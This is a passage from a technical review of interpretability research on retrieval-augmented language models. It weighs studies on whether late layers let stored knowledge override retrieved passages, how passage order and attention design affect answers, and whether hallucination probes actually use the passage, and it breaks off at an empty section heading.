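The researchers also gave the models all 20 retrieved passages, unfiltered, and found that they performed about as well as with one relevant passage. They infer that retrieving more text is often worthwhile. This is reasonable for easy questions from Natural Questions, where accuracy rose by 5.5 to 9.4 points, but on hard questions from Natural Questions and PopQA, accuracy fell in every model, by up to 22.5 points. The unfiltered set can also contain several relevant passages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

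### Do the late layers return to memory?

In the late layers, states with a relevant passage move towards those without one. Yeh and Li interpret this as parametric memory becoming more dominant. On their reading, the middle layers hold the retrieved information and the last layers reduce its influence. They saw the same movement in base models, which suggests that instruction tuning doesn't cause it. If their interpretation is right, retrieval would have limited effect on hard questions, where the model needs the passage most.

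The accuracy on hard questions is difficult to reconcile with this. By definition, each model got these questions wrong without a passage. With one relevant passage, the instruction-tuned models answered this percentage of them correctly:

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 62.1 | 70.5 | 44.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.8 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 35.3 |
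| Qwen3-Next 80B | 64.5 | 66.7 | 81.0 | 44.0 |

On the first three datasets, one passage corrected 62–81% of the answers, even though it moved the final state only slightly in the plots. The models might have answered some of these questions correctly on a second attempt without the passage. The base models allow a rough check of this, because they seldom refuse to answer. On hard PopQA questions, the base version of Gemma was right 9.7% of the time with a random passage and 76.7% of the time with a relevant one, so luck explains little of the gain.

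StrategyQA fits the memory account better. A model that guessed yes or no at random would get half the questions right, but Llama 4 got 35.3% right and 56.2% wrong, so it often kept its original wrong answer. Another possible explanation is that the model lacked some of the reasoning steps, since a passage counts as relevant if it supplies one of them.

A small shift can have a large effect because only its direction matters for a given pair of answers. If $u_{\text{Rome}}$ and $u_{\text{Paris}}$ are again the score vectors for the two words, a shift of $\Delta h$ in the final hidden state changes the log-odds by

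$$\Delta \log\frac{P(\text{Rome})}{P(\text{Paris})} = (u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}})\cdot \Delta h$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Rome starts at 10% and Paris at 90%, and that the product on the right is 4. The odds of Rome are then multiplied by $e^4 \approx 55$, and its probability rises to about 86%. If refusing moves the state ten times as far in another direction, PCA will plot that direction and the change from Paris to Rome will be almost invisible. Pooling two hundred questions makes this worse, because their answers lie in many different directions and two axes can't show them all.

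The probes give further reason to doubt that late layers discard the passage. Even in the last layer, a linear probe distinguished prompts with a relevant passage from prompts without one with high accuracy. Yeh and Li therefore base their argument on how far the states were from the probe's boundary:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|w^\top x_i + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $x_i$ is a state, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias. A smaller $d$ means the two groups are closer together. The table gives the distance in a middle layer and then in the final layer.

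| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.54 → 0.31 | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.73 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.61 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.44 → 0.25 | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.59 → 0.31 | 0.50 → 0.24 |

The distance shrinks in every case, by 30–52% in Gemma and Qwen3-Next but by only 4–25% in Llama 4. Yeh and Li illustrate the convergence with plots from Llama 4, so those plots may exaggerate it. PCA normally picks new axes for each layer, so distances are hard to compare between one layer's plot and another's.

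The remaining convergence could happen without the model returning to its stored knowledge. A prompt without a passage is hundreds of tokens shorter and has a different structure, which the middle layers may represent. The last layers mainly prepare the prediction of the next word. The model is about to give a short answer to the same question whether it has a relevant passage or none, so the two states should become more alike as information about the prompt's structure fades. This would happen in base models too. It also explains why states that lead to different answers can end up close together.

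For easy questions, the passage and memory support the same answer, so both accounts predict a small shift. Yeh and Li suggest that the passage acts as confirmation for these questions, and they tested this by comparing the probability that a model gave to its own correct answers with and without the passage. The probability rose significantly in all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA. On Natural Questions, it didn't rise significantly in any of them, and it fell on average in two. Confirmation therefore seems to depend on the kind of question. Yeh and Li did not intervene on late layers, which would be necessary to find out whether those layers give memory more weight than the passage when the two disagree.

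### The same passages in a different order

Pooling many questions hides differences between answers. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead varied only the order of the passages, giving models a question with the same five retrieved passages in all 120 possible orders. For each run, they compared the hidden state of the last prompt token with the model's answer.

The order of the passages mattered a great deal, even though all five together came to less than 1,000 tokens. The researchers fixed the position of the passage containing the answer, shuffled the other four, and measured how often this produced a wrong answer. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the rate was 50.8% when the passage with the answer came first, 71.4% when it came second, and between 82% and 86% when it came in any of the last three positions. The researchers don't make clear whether the rate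 counts questions or individual orders, so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

The result for the first position is the most surprising, because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The prompt puts the question before the passages, so when the key passage comes first, the text before it never changes. The key passage's hidden states are therefore identical at every layer in all 24 orders of the other four passages, yet the model still gives different answers. The difference must arise at the later passages, where the order determines which tokens can attend to which, or at the last prompt token, which gathers information from all the passages.

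In Ok and Lee's tests, models used retrieved passages less well when the question came first, so placing it there may add to the instability. *Stable-RAG* doesn't report results with the question after the passages, so it can't show how much the question's position contributes.

To find where the runs diverge, Zhang and colleagues grouped the 120 hidden states at several layers. They took the state closest to the centre of each group, assigned its answer to the whole group, and checked this against the answers that the model actually gave. The F1 score combines precision and recall, with 100% meaning a perfect match. Averaged over 10,000 questions, the scores were:

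| Layer | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.9% | 69.3% |
| 16 | 79.6% | 81.3% |
| 24 | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Last | 87.6% | 83.9% |

The groups match the answers better in deeper layers. In Llama 3, most of the improvement comes between layers 8 and 16, and in Qwen3 between layers 16 and 24. The high scores at layer 8 may mean little, because if 96 of the 120 orders lead to the same answer, even arbitrary groups labelled with that answer would be right about 80% of the time. The researchers don't report such a baseline, so the increase is better evidence than the scores at layer 8.

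For individual questions, they also plotted the states with PCA. In shallow layers, runs with different answers were mixed together, while in deep layers, runs with the same answer formed clear clusters. This supports the view that final states mainly encode the upcoming answer. The same kind of plot did not reveal the answer in Yeh and Li's pooled data, but here the question and passages were the same in every run, so the answer was the main thing left to vary.

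The states may encode the wording of the answer as well as its content. When asked when a law was introduced, a model answered "1913." before further training and "introduced in April 1913." afterwards. Both answers rely on the same fact from the passages. Zhang and colleagues found more clusters after this training for questions whose answers had been stable, and attribute the increase mainly to such changes in phrasing. Clusters in the final layer can therefore separate because the next word differs, even when the model has integrated the evidence in the same way.

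They call the clusters reasoning modes and the paths towards them reasoning trajectories. This interpretation goes further than the data, which show only that states leading to different answers become easier to tell apart. Their method for reducing the instability doesn't depend on it. The method decodes one answer from each cluster and trains the model to prefer a correct one. With one of the retrievers, this raised Llama 3's accuracy on Natural Questions from 45.8% to 52.0%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary preference training, which didn't use the different orders. After training with the clusters, the rate of wrong answers from shuffling was still 28.3% with the key passage first and 73.0% with it last.

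The experiment suggests that the choice between answers becomes visible at the last prompt token in the middle layers and clearer in later layers. It doesn't show that the model compares whole passages in a separate stage, because the same pattern would appear if attention heads copied candidate answers from all five passages and the passages' order changed how much weight each candidate received.

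### Which layers can look across passages

All three models that Yeh and Li studied restrict long-range attention in most of their layers because it uses a lot of memory and computing power. This design partly determines which layers can combine information from two passages.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pattern of five local layers for every global layer, starting with a local one. In a local layer, a token can attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the global layers of the 4B version as 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. The technical report gives the same pattern for the larger models.

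A 256-word passage is roughly 340 tokens long, so four passages take up about 1,360 tokens and exceed the local window. If the passages come at the end of the prompt, the last token can attend directly to about three of them in a local layer, and to the first one only in a global layer. Information can still travel further through intermediate tokens. Each local layer can pass it on by up to 1,023 positions, so $n$ local layers in a row can carry it

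$$n \times 1{,}023 \text{ tokens}$$

The five local layers before the first global layer can together cover 5,115 tokens, which is more than enough for four passages. Twenty passages take up about 6,800 tokens, so the first few can't affect the last token until layer 6.

Llama 4 also has long-range layers at regular intervals, but its local layers work differently. According to Hugging Face (2025), three out of four layers can attend only within chunks of 8,192 tokens, while every fourth layer can attend to the full context. The chunks don't overlap (vLLM, 2025), so in a local layer, the first token of a chunk can't attend to the token just before it. Adding more local layers doesn't help, because none of them passes information across the boundary. The model can combine information from passages on opposite sides of the boundary only in a full-context layer or in layers above one.

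Yeh and Li's prompts with one or four passages fit into a single chunk, and those with 20 probably do too. Within a chunk, a local layer works like ordinary causal attention, so chunking can't be the reason that random passages separate by layer 23 or that relevant and distracting ones stay mixed until about layer 35.

Three quarters of Qwen3-Next's layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that uses less compute and has no window, and the rest use standard attention, as Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* explains. Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes the pattern as three DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. A DeltaNet layer processes the text from left to right and updates a state of fixed size, while an attention layer can look up individual earlier tokens. Information from two passages can therefore combine in the first layer, but only in compressed form.

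Alibaba Cloud reports that linear attention is fast but weak at recall. If so, the heads in Qwen3-Next that copy a particular word, such as "Rome", from a passage should be mostly in its full-attention layers, which are every fourth layer. This would fit the earlier finding that Mamba models relied on stored answers more often than attention models did. But nobody seems to have mapped these heads in Qwen3-Next, and its DeltaNet layers, which use linear attention, may well be able to copy short pieces of text.

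None of these designs requires a model to process words first, then sentences, then passages. Gemma's permitted range expands from 1,024 tokens to the whole prompt at layer 6, returns to 1,024 at layer 7, and repeats this pattern through the remaining layers. Even its first layer can cover several passages at once. However, evidence from a distant passage might appear suddenly at a global layer, and researchers could mistake this for the start of a passage-level stage. Measuring just before and after each global layer would help rule out this mistake.

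Models can apparently predict text well without long-range attention in most layers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* found that using more local layers or a much shorter window barely changed how well a model predicted text. But that result is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on something a thousand tokens back, so it may not hold for those that do, such as an answer taken from the first of 20 passages.

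The results from *Stable-RAG* may not carry over to these designs. Llama 3 and Qwen3 8B can attend to the whole prompt in every layer and use rotary position encoding throughout. Llama 4 omits position encoding in its global layers, and Enouen and Galhotra found that models of this mixed kind relied less on an item's position to retrieve it. Such models might be less sensitive to passage order, though the causal mask would still make order matter.

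Newer models have kept the mixture. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes 52 layers in a repeating pattern of three local layers and one global layer, where the local layers have windows of 2,048 tokens. Qwen has used its hybrid design from version 3.5 through 3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next replaces standard attention with a sparse version, in which a small component selects the blocks of text that seem important. Whether the model can combine two passages in one of these sparse layers therefore depends on the question and the passages themselves, as well as on the layer's position in the network.

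## Late layers: does stored knowledge override the passage?

Yeh and Li suggested that late layers return to stored knowledge, but they didn't intervene on those layers. Other researchers have, usually to make models follow their passages more closely. If middle layers take in the passage's answer, Rome, and late layers shift the output back to the stored answer, Paris, then bypassing or weakening the late layers should make the model more likely to answer Rome.

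Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) state this idea most explicitly in *LFD* (Layer Fused Decoding). They divide the network into shallow layers that handle local context, middle layers that bring in distant evidence, and deep layers that rely mainly on stored knowledge.

### The noise experiment

The division grew out of an odd observation. Adding irrelevant documents to a prompt that already contains the answer sometimes makes a model more accurate. In Llama 2 7B, twelve irrelevant Wikipedia documents raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 57.5% to 63.8%, although four lowered it to 55.6%. Sun, Zou and colleagues used such documents to find out which layers respond to the evidence:

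1. They gave the model a question, one document containing the answer, and 0, 4, 8 or 12 irrelevant documents.
2. They deleted the text that determined the answer and ran the prompt again.
3. At the last prompt token, they compared each layer's MLP outputs from the two runs by cosine similarity. Low similarity means that the evidence made a large difference at that layer.
4. For prompts without irrelevant documents, they also blocked the last token's attention to the evidence and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new attention weights.

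In Llama 2 7B, similarity stayed high up to layer 14, fell in layers 15 to 26, and then rose again by up to 0.1. The attention measure peaked at layer 21. Adding many irrelevant documents made the evidence matter more in the middle layers. Three other models, tested without irrelevant documents, showed a similar pattern:

| Model | Shallow | Middle | Deep | Attention peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1–14 | 15–26 | 27–32 | 21 |
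| Mistral 7B | 1–14 | 15–29 | 30–32 | 20 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1–16 | 17–27 | 28–30 | 20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1–19 | 20–33 | 34–36 | 24 |

The middle part has good support. All four attention peaks are about two thirds of the way up the layers. The peak in Qwen3 8B is close to where Shan and colleagues' counting heads begin and where Enouen and Galhotra found that the model fetches an item.

The evidence for the deep part is weaker, because neither measurement detects memory. Blocking the evidence only rescales the remaining attention weights, so the divergence for one head depends on a single number, the share $p$ of its attention that had gone to the evidence:

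$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\Big[p\ln 2 + (1-p)\ln\frac{2(1-p)}{2-p} + \ln\frac{2}{2-p}\Big]$$

It is about 0.036 when $p$ is 10% and 0.075 when $p$ is 20%. A decline in the deep layers therefore means that the last token takes less information from the evidence in those layers. That would also happen if earlier layers had already supplied the necessary information, and Sun, Zou and colleagues suggest that deep layers may be processing information captured earlier. The MLP outputs could also become similar again because late layers are preparing the next word.

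The label "local context" for the shallow layers is also doubtful. Both measurements use the last prompt token, so they miss how the passage can suppress recall in early layers at the "Tower" token. They also don't measure how far back a shallow layer attends.

### Adding an earlier prediction to the last one

Layer Fused Decoding tries to recover the passage's answer before the deep layers can override it. For each MLP layer, it converts the hidden state before and after the MLP into word probabilities, as Fouilhé and colleagues did after each layer. The internal knowledge score is the divergence between them:

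$$\text{IKS}_\ell = \text{JSD}\big(p_\ell^{\text{before}},\, p_\ell^{\text{after}}\big)$$

The method picks the layer with the lowest score in the second half of the network. It excludes words whose probability in that layer is too low, then adds the layer's log-probabilities to those of the last layer. Suppose the last layer gives Paris 0.6 and Rome 0.4, while the chosen layer gives Paris 0.2 and Rome 0.8. Adding log-probabilities amounts to multiplying probabilities, which gives 0.12 for Paris and 0.32 for Rome. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, Rome's probability is about 0.73.

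The score counts every change an MLP makes to the prediction as a sign of memory. But an MLP that raises Rome, the passage's answer, from 0.6 to 0.9 changes the prediction as much as one that raises Paris, the stored answer, by the same amount. A low score shows that the MLP changed the prediction little, whether toward the passage or toward memory.

Sun, Zou and colleagues compared the method with ordinary decoding and with a version of it that chose the intermediate layer at random. The table gives percent accuracy for the three in that order. The last two datasets require combining facts from several documents.

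| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.5 / 59.3 / 59.5 | 42.4 / 43.1 / 45.3 | 29.0 / 29.8 / 31.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 / 62.7 / 63.6 | 58.8 / 60.1 / 60.8 | 53.9 / 55.4 / 56.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.5 / 48.6 / 54.1 | 38.8 / 37.6 / 45.3 | 26.1 / 34.0 / 42.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.2 / 73.6 / 73.8 | 67.6 / 69.7 / 70.2 | 62.5 / 62.9 / 63.0 |

The method improved every score in the table, but in Mistral and Qwen3, picking a layer at random gave more than half of each gain. The choice of layer mattered far more in DeepSeek. Picking from the first half of the network usually helped little or lowered scores, though in Qwen3 it gave half of the gain on HotpotQA. Some of the benefit may therefore come from averaging two predictions, regardless of which layer supplies the extra one.

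For Llama 2 on Natural Questions, the chosen layers cluster around layer 26, the last of the middle layers. The best fixed layers were 24 to 26 on that dataset and 22 on HotpotQA. This fits the idea that evidence accumulates at the last token until shortly before the deep layers begin.

Another control is hard to reconcile with the division. Accuracy was almost the same when the method could choose from all the layers as when it could choose only from the second half. Choosing from the first half gave clearly worse results in most models, so the lowest scores must usually lie in the second half. If the score measured memory, the shallow layers, which handle local context under the division, would be using more memory than the layers around 26. More probably, the score isn't a reliable measure of memory in shallow layers, where converting a hidden state into word probabilities often gives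 meaningless results.

Some of the errors the method corrected don't look like errors of memory either. One question asks which battle won the Texans their independence, and the passage describes the Battle of San Jacinto as a fight that lasted 18 minutes. With ordinary decoding, Llama 2 answered "18 minutes". Another question asks which studio Riot Games acquired. The passage says Riot acquired Wargaming Sydney and renamed it Riot Sydney, and the model answered "Riot Sydney". Both wrong answers came from the passage, so stored knowledge hadn't overridden it.

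In the Riot example, the fused version repeated almost the whole sentence from the passage, including both names. The researchers counted a response as correct if it contained an accepted answer, which favored longer responses. They don't report how much of the gain came from length.

### When the model reads the passage and still gets it wrong

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *ReDeEP*, studied hallucinations, which they defined as statements that are unsupported or contradicted by a correct and relevant passage. They used responses from Llama 2 7B that people had already checked. To measure the use of stored knowledge, they calculated the same before-and-after divergence at each MLP. To measure the use of the passage, they averaged the final-layer states of the tokens that each attention head attended to most, then compared this average with the final-layer state of the token being written.

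In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the passage score was higher for truthful responses. The heads where it differed most tended to be copying heads, whose weights pass on the tokens they attend to, though the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). In the later layers, the MLP score was higher for hallucinated responses. This pattern looks much like Sun, Zou and colleagues' division, but both scores are indirect measures.

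Sun, Zang and colleagues controlled their interventions better than most researchers in this area. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers, and compared the effect with disrupting other heads in the same layers. They also multiplied the outputs of the five MLPs most associated with hallucination by ten, and compared the effect with doing the same to MLPs in adjacent layers. Both interventions lowered the probability of the truthful answer more than their controls did.

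Matching controls by layer helps to show that these particular heads and MLPs matter. It provides weaker evidence about depth, because every control was in the same layer or a neighbouring one. Multiplying an MLP's output by ten also puts the network in a state it would never normally reach. The truthful answer could become less likely because the model recalls a stored fact too strongly or because its computation has broken down. Also measuring the probability of the stored answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

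Their follow-up tests support the idea that models can take in evidence and then lose it. In 65.2% of the hallucinated cases they examined, the text that the heads attended to most contained information from a truthful answer. GPT-4o judged whether it did, and a model can attend to text without using it. But the researchers had excluded cases with above-average MLP scores to limit the influence of memory, so the model lost the evidence in many cases where they had measured no unusually strong recall. They suggest that some heads may suppress what the copying heads retrieve, as heads did in Campregher and colleagues' experiments.

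They also removed one MLP at a time and measured the model's bias towards its stored answers, using 1,000 examples per dataset:

| MLP removed | HotpotQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.44% | +5.10% | +4.45% |
| Layer 1 | +1.33% | +3.30% | not available |
| Layer 16 | −1.61% | +2.18% | +2.16% |
| Layer 32 | +0.52% | +1.24% | +2.55% |

Removing layer 16 reduced the bias more than removing layer 32 on two of the three datasets. Layer 16 is halfway up the network, in the part that Sun, Zou and colleagues assign to external evidence. Stored knowledge thus seems to start influencing the model well before the deep layers, which fits the standard account of recall. However, part of the effect of removing layer 16 may arise in later layers.

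To reduce hallucinations, Sun, Zang and colleagues amplified copying heads and weakened the selected MLPs whenever their detector flagged a token. For each of three Llama models, GPT-4o preferred the new response in 155 to 170 of 450 comparisons and the original in 97 to 112, with the rest tied. Because the method changes heads and MLPs together, we can't tell from these comparisons which change helped.

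### Silencing eight MLPs

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) intervened only on MLPs in *ParamMute*. They measured the share of active MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, comparing responses that agreed with a passage with responses that conflicted with it. Most layers showed little difference, but several middle-to-deep layers were more active in conflicting responses. They silenced the eight MLPs with the largest gaps, then trained the model to prefer answers that depended on the passage.

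The comparison used to select those layers doesn't quite test whether the model overrides a passage. The model answered each question several times without the passage, and its most common answer counted as conflicting if it contradicted the passage. Because the passage was accurate, conflicting answers were wrong. The difference in activity might therefore reflect the difference between wrong and correct recall, whether or not the model would have followed the passage.

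The tests used questions where the stored answer was wrong. The table shows how often the output matched the passage's answer or the stored one, averaged over six datasets. Except where noted, the model also received the extra training.

| What they silenced | Passage's answer | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, no extra training | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Nothing | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| The eight selected MLPs | 69.5% | 6.2% |
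| The selected MLPs, no extra training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| MLPs in middle layers | 67.1% | 6.9% |
| MLPs in randomly chosen layers | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| MLPs in the lowest layers | 62.3% | 7.2% |
| Attention instead of MLPs | 68.4% | 6.8% |

Silencing the selected MLPs without any training made the passage's answer 5.2 points more common and the stored answer 4.6 points less common. This is the best evidence here that middle-to-deep MLPs help stored knowledge override the passage. But training alone had about the same effect, and combining it with silencing lowered the rate of stored answers by only another 0.8 points.

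All the location controls included training, which could have repaired some of the damage and made the layers look more alike. A fairer test of location would silence random or middle MLPs without training. Huang and colleagues also selected the layers using the same collection of questions that they used for these scores. They did test on a separate benchmark, ConFiQA, but a competing method that trained the model without silencing anything produced the passage's answer slightly more often than theirs there.

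They also varied the number of silenced MLPs from one to fifteen. Stored answers became rarer as more MLPs were silenced, but with ten silenced, the passage's answer also became sharply less common. Some of these layers must therefore also help the model use the passage, so the layers don't divide cleanly into those that use evidence and those that recall stored knowledge.

### What a better score can show

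These methods improve answers for the same basic reason, whether or not the three-part division is correct. Ignoring the final normalisation, one can write the model's preference for Rome over Paris as a sum of what each layer contributes:

$$D = \log\frac{P(\text{Rome})}{P(\text{Paris})} = \sum_\ell d_\ell$$

An intervention can correct an error at a different layer from where it arose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early layers contribute −3, the middle layers +2.5 and the late layers nothing. The total is −0.5, so the model answers Paris. If an experimenter adds 1 at layer 26, the total becomes +0.5 and the answer changes to Rome, although the late layers did not contribute to the original error.

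This also limits what one can infer from very small changes. Giannetti, Trappolini and colleagues (*The Mechanics of Interference*, 2026) changed a few features of the hidden states in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and corrected up to 94% of the answers that misleading documents had made wrong. They conclude that interference from such documents is localised. But their method searches for a sparse change that produces the right answer. If one direction in the hidden state separates the right answer from the wrong one, a small change along it can correct the error even when many components caused it.

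*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes a method that trains models to copy fragments of the passage into their responses. With 365 training examples, the method improved results on the FaithEval benchmark by 12.2% to 24.5%. The paper's analysis attributes the improvement to a change in the model's confidence in its stored knowledge rather than to a better representation of the passage.

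A direct test of late override would use questions where the passage and memory disagree, and record the probability of both answers. The experimenter would replace the late MLP outputs at the last token with those from a matched prompt about an entity the model knows nothing about, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. If late recall normally shifts the answer back toward memory, the remembered answer, Paris, should become less likely and the passage's answer, Rome, more likely. Replacing the same number of middle MLP outputs would show whether the effect depends on depth.

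### Restoring recall requires an early change

Farahani and colleagues came closer to this when they found that copying from the passage was easier to induce than recall of stored knowledge. Their steering worked at depths that complicate the idea that models return to stored knowledge in late layers.

The steering vector came from two kinds of sentence that mentioned a false answer. In relevant sentences, the answer was part of a false claim about the entity. In irrelevant ones, it appeared in an unrelated statement, such as Dublin being known for its rainy gardening season. The vector was the mean hidden state for irrelevant sentences minus the mean for relevant ones, $v = \bar h_{\text{irrelevant}} - \bar h_{\text{relevant}}$. Adding a multiple of $v$ pushed the model towards recall, and subtracting one pushed the model towards copying.

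Restoring recall required a multiplier of 30, compared with 3 for inducing copying, and made the output noticeably less fluent. Restoring recall worked best in the early to middle layers, while inducing copying worked best in the middle to late layers. With the question placed first, the rate of correct stored answers on PopQA rose from almost zero to 66% in Gemma 2 2B at layer 6, its best layer. The rate reached about 74% in T5Gemma 2B at layer 3 and 25% in the smaller OLMo 2 1B at layer 5.

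Steering at the last token in late layers reduced copying but didn't restore recall. If those layers normally brought the stored answer back, one would expect steering there to affect recall. Farahani and colleagues take this result to mean that the model had already accepted the context. Steering did restore recall when applied at the false answer in the passage. It made later layers attend less to that word and more to the entity, while the MLPs' contribution to the stored answer rose only slightly. Recall therefore seems to have returned mainly because the model stopped copying.

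This result may not generalise widely. The instructions were to copy an answer from the context if there was one and otherwise to use stored knowledge, which may explain why copying was so easy to induce. The vector also represents relevance more directly than memory, so a vector built from recalled facts might work elsewhere. Still, the experiment supports the view that models use the passage in late layers, and it does not support the idea that memory dominates only at the end.

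### Neurons that hold copying back

A late layer might also reduce a passage's influence without recalling stored knowledge. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied entropy neurons, a small group in the last MLP layer. These neurons write mostly in directions that barely affect the relative scores of words, but they can still change the prediction's confidence because the final normalisation rescales the whole hidden state.

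For each neuron, the researchers calculated how much of its output vector $w$ lies in those directions, the columns of $V_0$:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

They chose neurons with high values of $\rho$ and little effect on the variance of word scores. Twelve neurons in Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, met both criteria. They then fixed each neuron's activity at its average value and tested the model on repeated statements, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons.

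Fixing the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer in only 1.0% of cases in Phi-1.5 and 0.1% to 0.5% in the other four models. The effect was larger than for about 98% or 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, but only about 91% in Mistral and 93% in Pythia.

The next table shows which answers changed to the passage's answer. Each cell gives the percentage for entropy neurons, then the average for random neurons.

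| Model | From the stored answer | From neither answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 2.5 / 0.3 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 3.3 / 0.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 / 0.9 | 6.2 / 0.2 |

In four of the five models, most of the distinctive effect came from cases where the model had given neither the stored answer nor the passage's. Fixing the neurons made the model copy the passage more often, but it rarely changed a stored answer (Paris) to the passage's (Rome), and in three models fixing random neurons did so more often. Tighidet and colleagues therefore have evidence that the last layer restrains copying, but not that it does so by supplying a stored fact. This part of the network can weaken the passage's influence, as Sun, Zou and colleagues propose, without relying on stored knowledge.

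The size of the effect also depends heavily on the value the neurons are set to. In Llama 3 8B, setting the same neurons to their median activity changed the answer's source in 0.1% of cases, while setting them three standard deviations above their average, or to their maximum if that was lower, changed it in 99.5%. Extreme activity in a few late neurons can therefore control the answer, but the median result is a better guide to how much they affect it in ordinary use.

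## Do the probes detect use of the context?

Probing results are easier to misinterpret than intervention results. Even when the relevant passage is in the prompt, a probe may separate supported answers from hallucinated ones by their wording alone. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model checked the answers against the passage.

### The same probe without the passage

Magata and Shimomura (2026), in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested this by taking the passage away. They used teacher forcing, in which researchers run a ready-made answer through the model instead of letting it write its own. The probes had to tell correct answers from hard negatives, which are plausible wrong ones. The model read one of three inputs:

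- the question, the passage and the answer
- the question and the answer
- the answer alone

Suppose a company's annual report states revenue of $4.2 million and the hard negative says $4.6 million. If the model is given only the answer, it has no report to check the figure against. A probe that still succeeds must be relying on the answer's style or on the model's stored knowledge of the company.

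Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong answers for one test set after reading the question, the passage and the correct answer. On that set, the probes did almost as well with the answer alone as with all three inputs.

The main result is on PHANTOM (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions about long financial documents. A hidden-state probe given all three inputs reached an AUPRC of 0.97. The answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline.

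AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. To calculate it, one ranks the answers by the probe's score and works down the list. Precision is the share of answers so far that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of all hallucinated answers found so far. The AUPRC is roughly the average precision at the points where another hallucinated answer turns up. If four answers come out in the order hallucinated, correct, hallucinated, correct, the precision is 1 at the first hit and 2/3 at the second, so the score is about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking of a long list scores about $b$, the share of answers that are hallucinated, and the audit's percentage compares what lies above that level:

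$$\frac{\text{AUPRC}_{\text{answer alone}} - b}{\text{AUPRC}_{\text{all three}} - b} = 0.806$$

If half the answers were hallucinated, the answer-only score would be $0.5 + 0.806 \times 0.47 \approx 0.88$. A detector with that score would look good at finding hallucinations, although it had no access to the evidence.

Two controls check the procedure for mistakes. The shuffled-label control assigns the labels at random, so a probe that still beat the baseline would point to a leak between the training and test data. The hash-answer control replaces the answer's words with a meaningless code. Magata and Shimomura conclude from these controls that the signal lies in the natural sequence of words in the answer.

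The 80.6% is the share of the signal that a probe can get without the passage. The full probe may still use the passage in cases it could have solved from the wording alone. The remaining 19.4% came from adding the question and the passage at the same time, so the passage may not account for all of it.

A complementary test keeps the answer fixed and changes the passage. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this test to a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to precise numbers the retrieved passages don't support. In the question-answering case, the feature's activation dropped when the researchers edited the passage to agree with the answer or removed the passage. The answer's wording can't explain the drop, because it stayed the same. However, the evidence comes from a few selected cases.

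On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers and there is no retrieved passage, Magata and Shimomura found that the answer alone was much less informative. Adding the question helped modestly but consistently. This suggests that machine-written wrong answers cause much of the problem. However, TruthfulQA's answers are also short, and its false ones are common misconceptions, to which a model may assign as much probability as to the truth. The contrast therefore can't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers.

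Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a similar problem across 22 detection methods and 12 models. Their scores are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. On HaluEval, a baseline that compares only the answers' texts scored 0.98, and their own probe scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers, the probe's score fell to 0.62. The baseline scored 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so comparing the texts was less effective there too. The baseline's scores are hard to interpret because the printed formula gives both answers in a pair the same score, but this doesn't affect the probe's fall from 0.96 to 0.62.

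The test closest to ordinary retrieval uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which models write answers from passages and people mark the errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Their table also includes two scores outside that range, 0.39 and 0.78, but most of the methods did little better than guessing.

The ProbeRAG probe reads each statement without a question or passage, so it is always in the answer-only condition. The password probes of Ju and colleagues avoid this problem because the question they read never changes and the passwords are random.

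### Labels without a conflict

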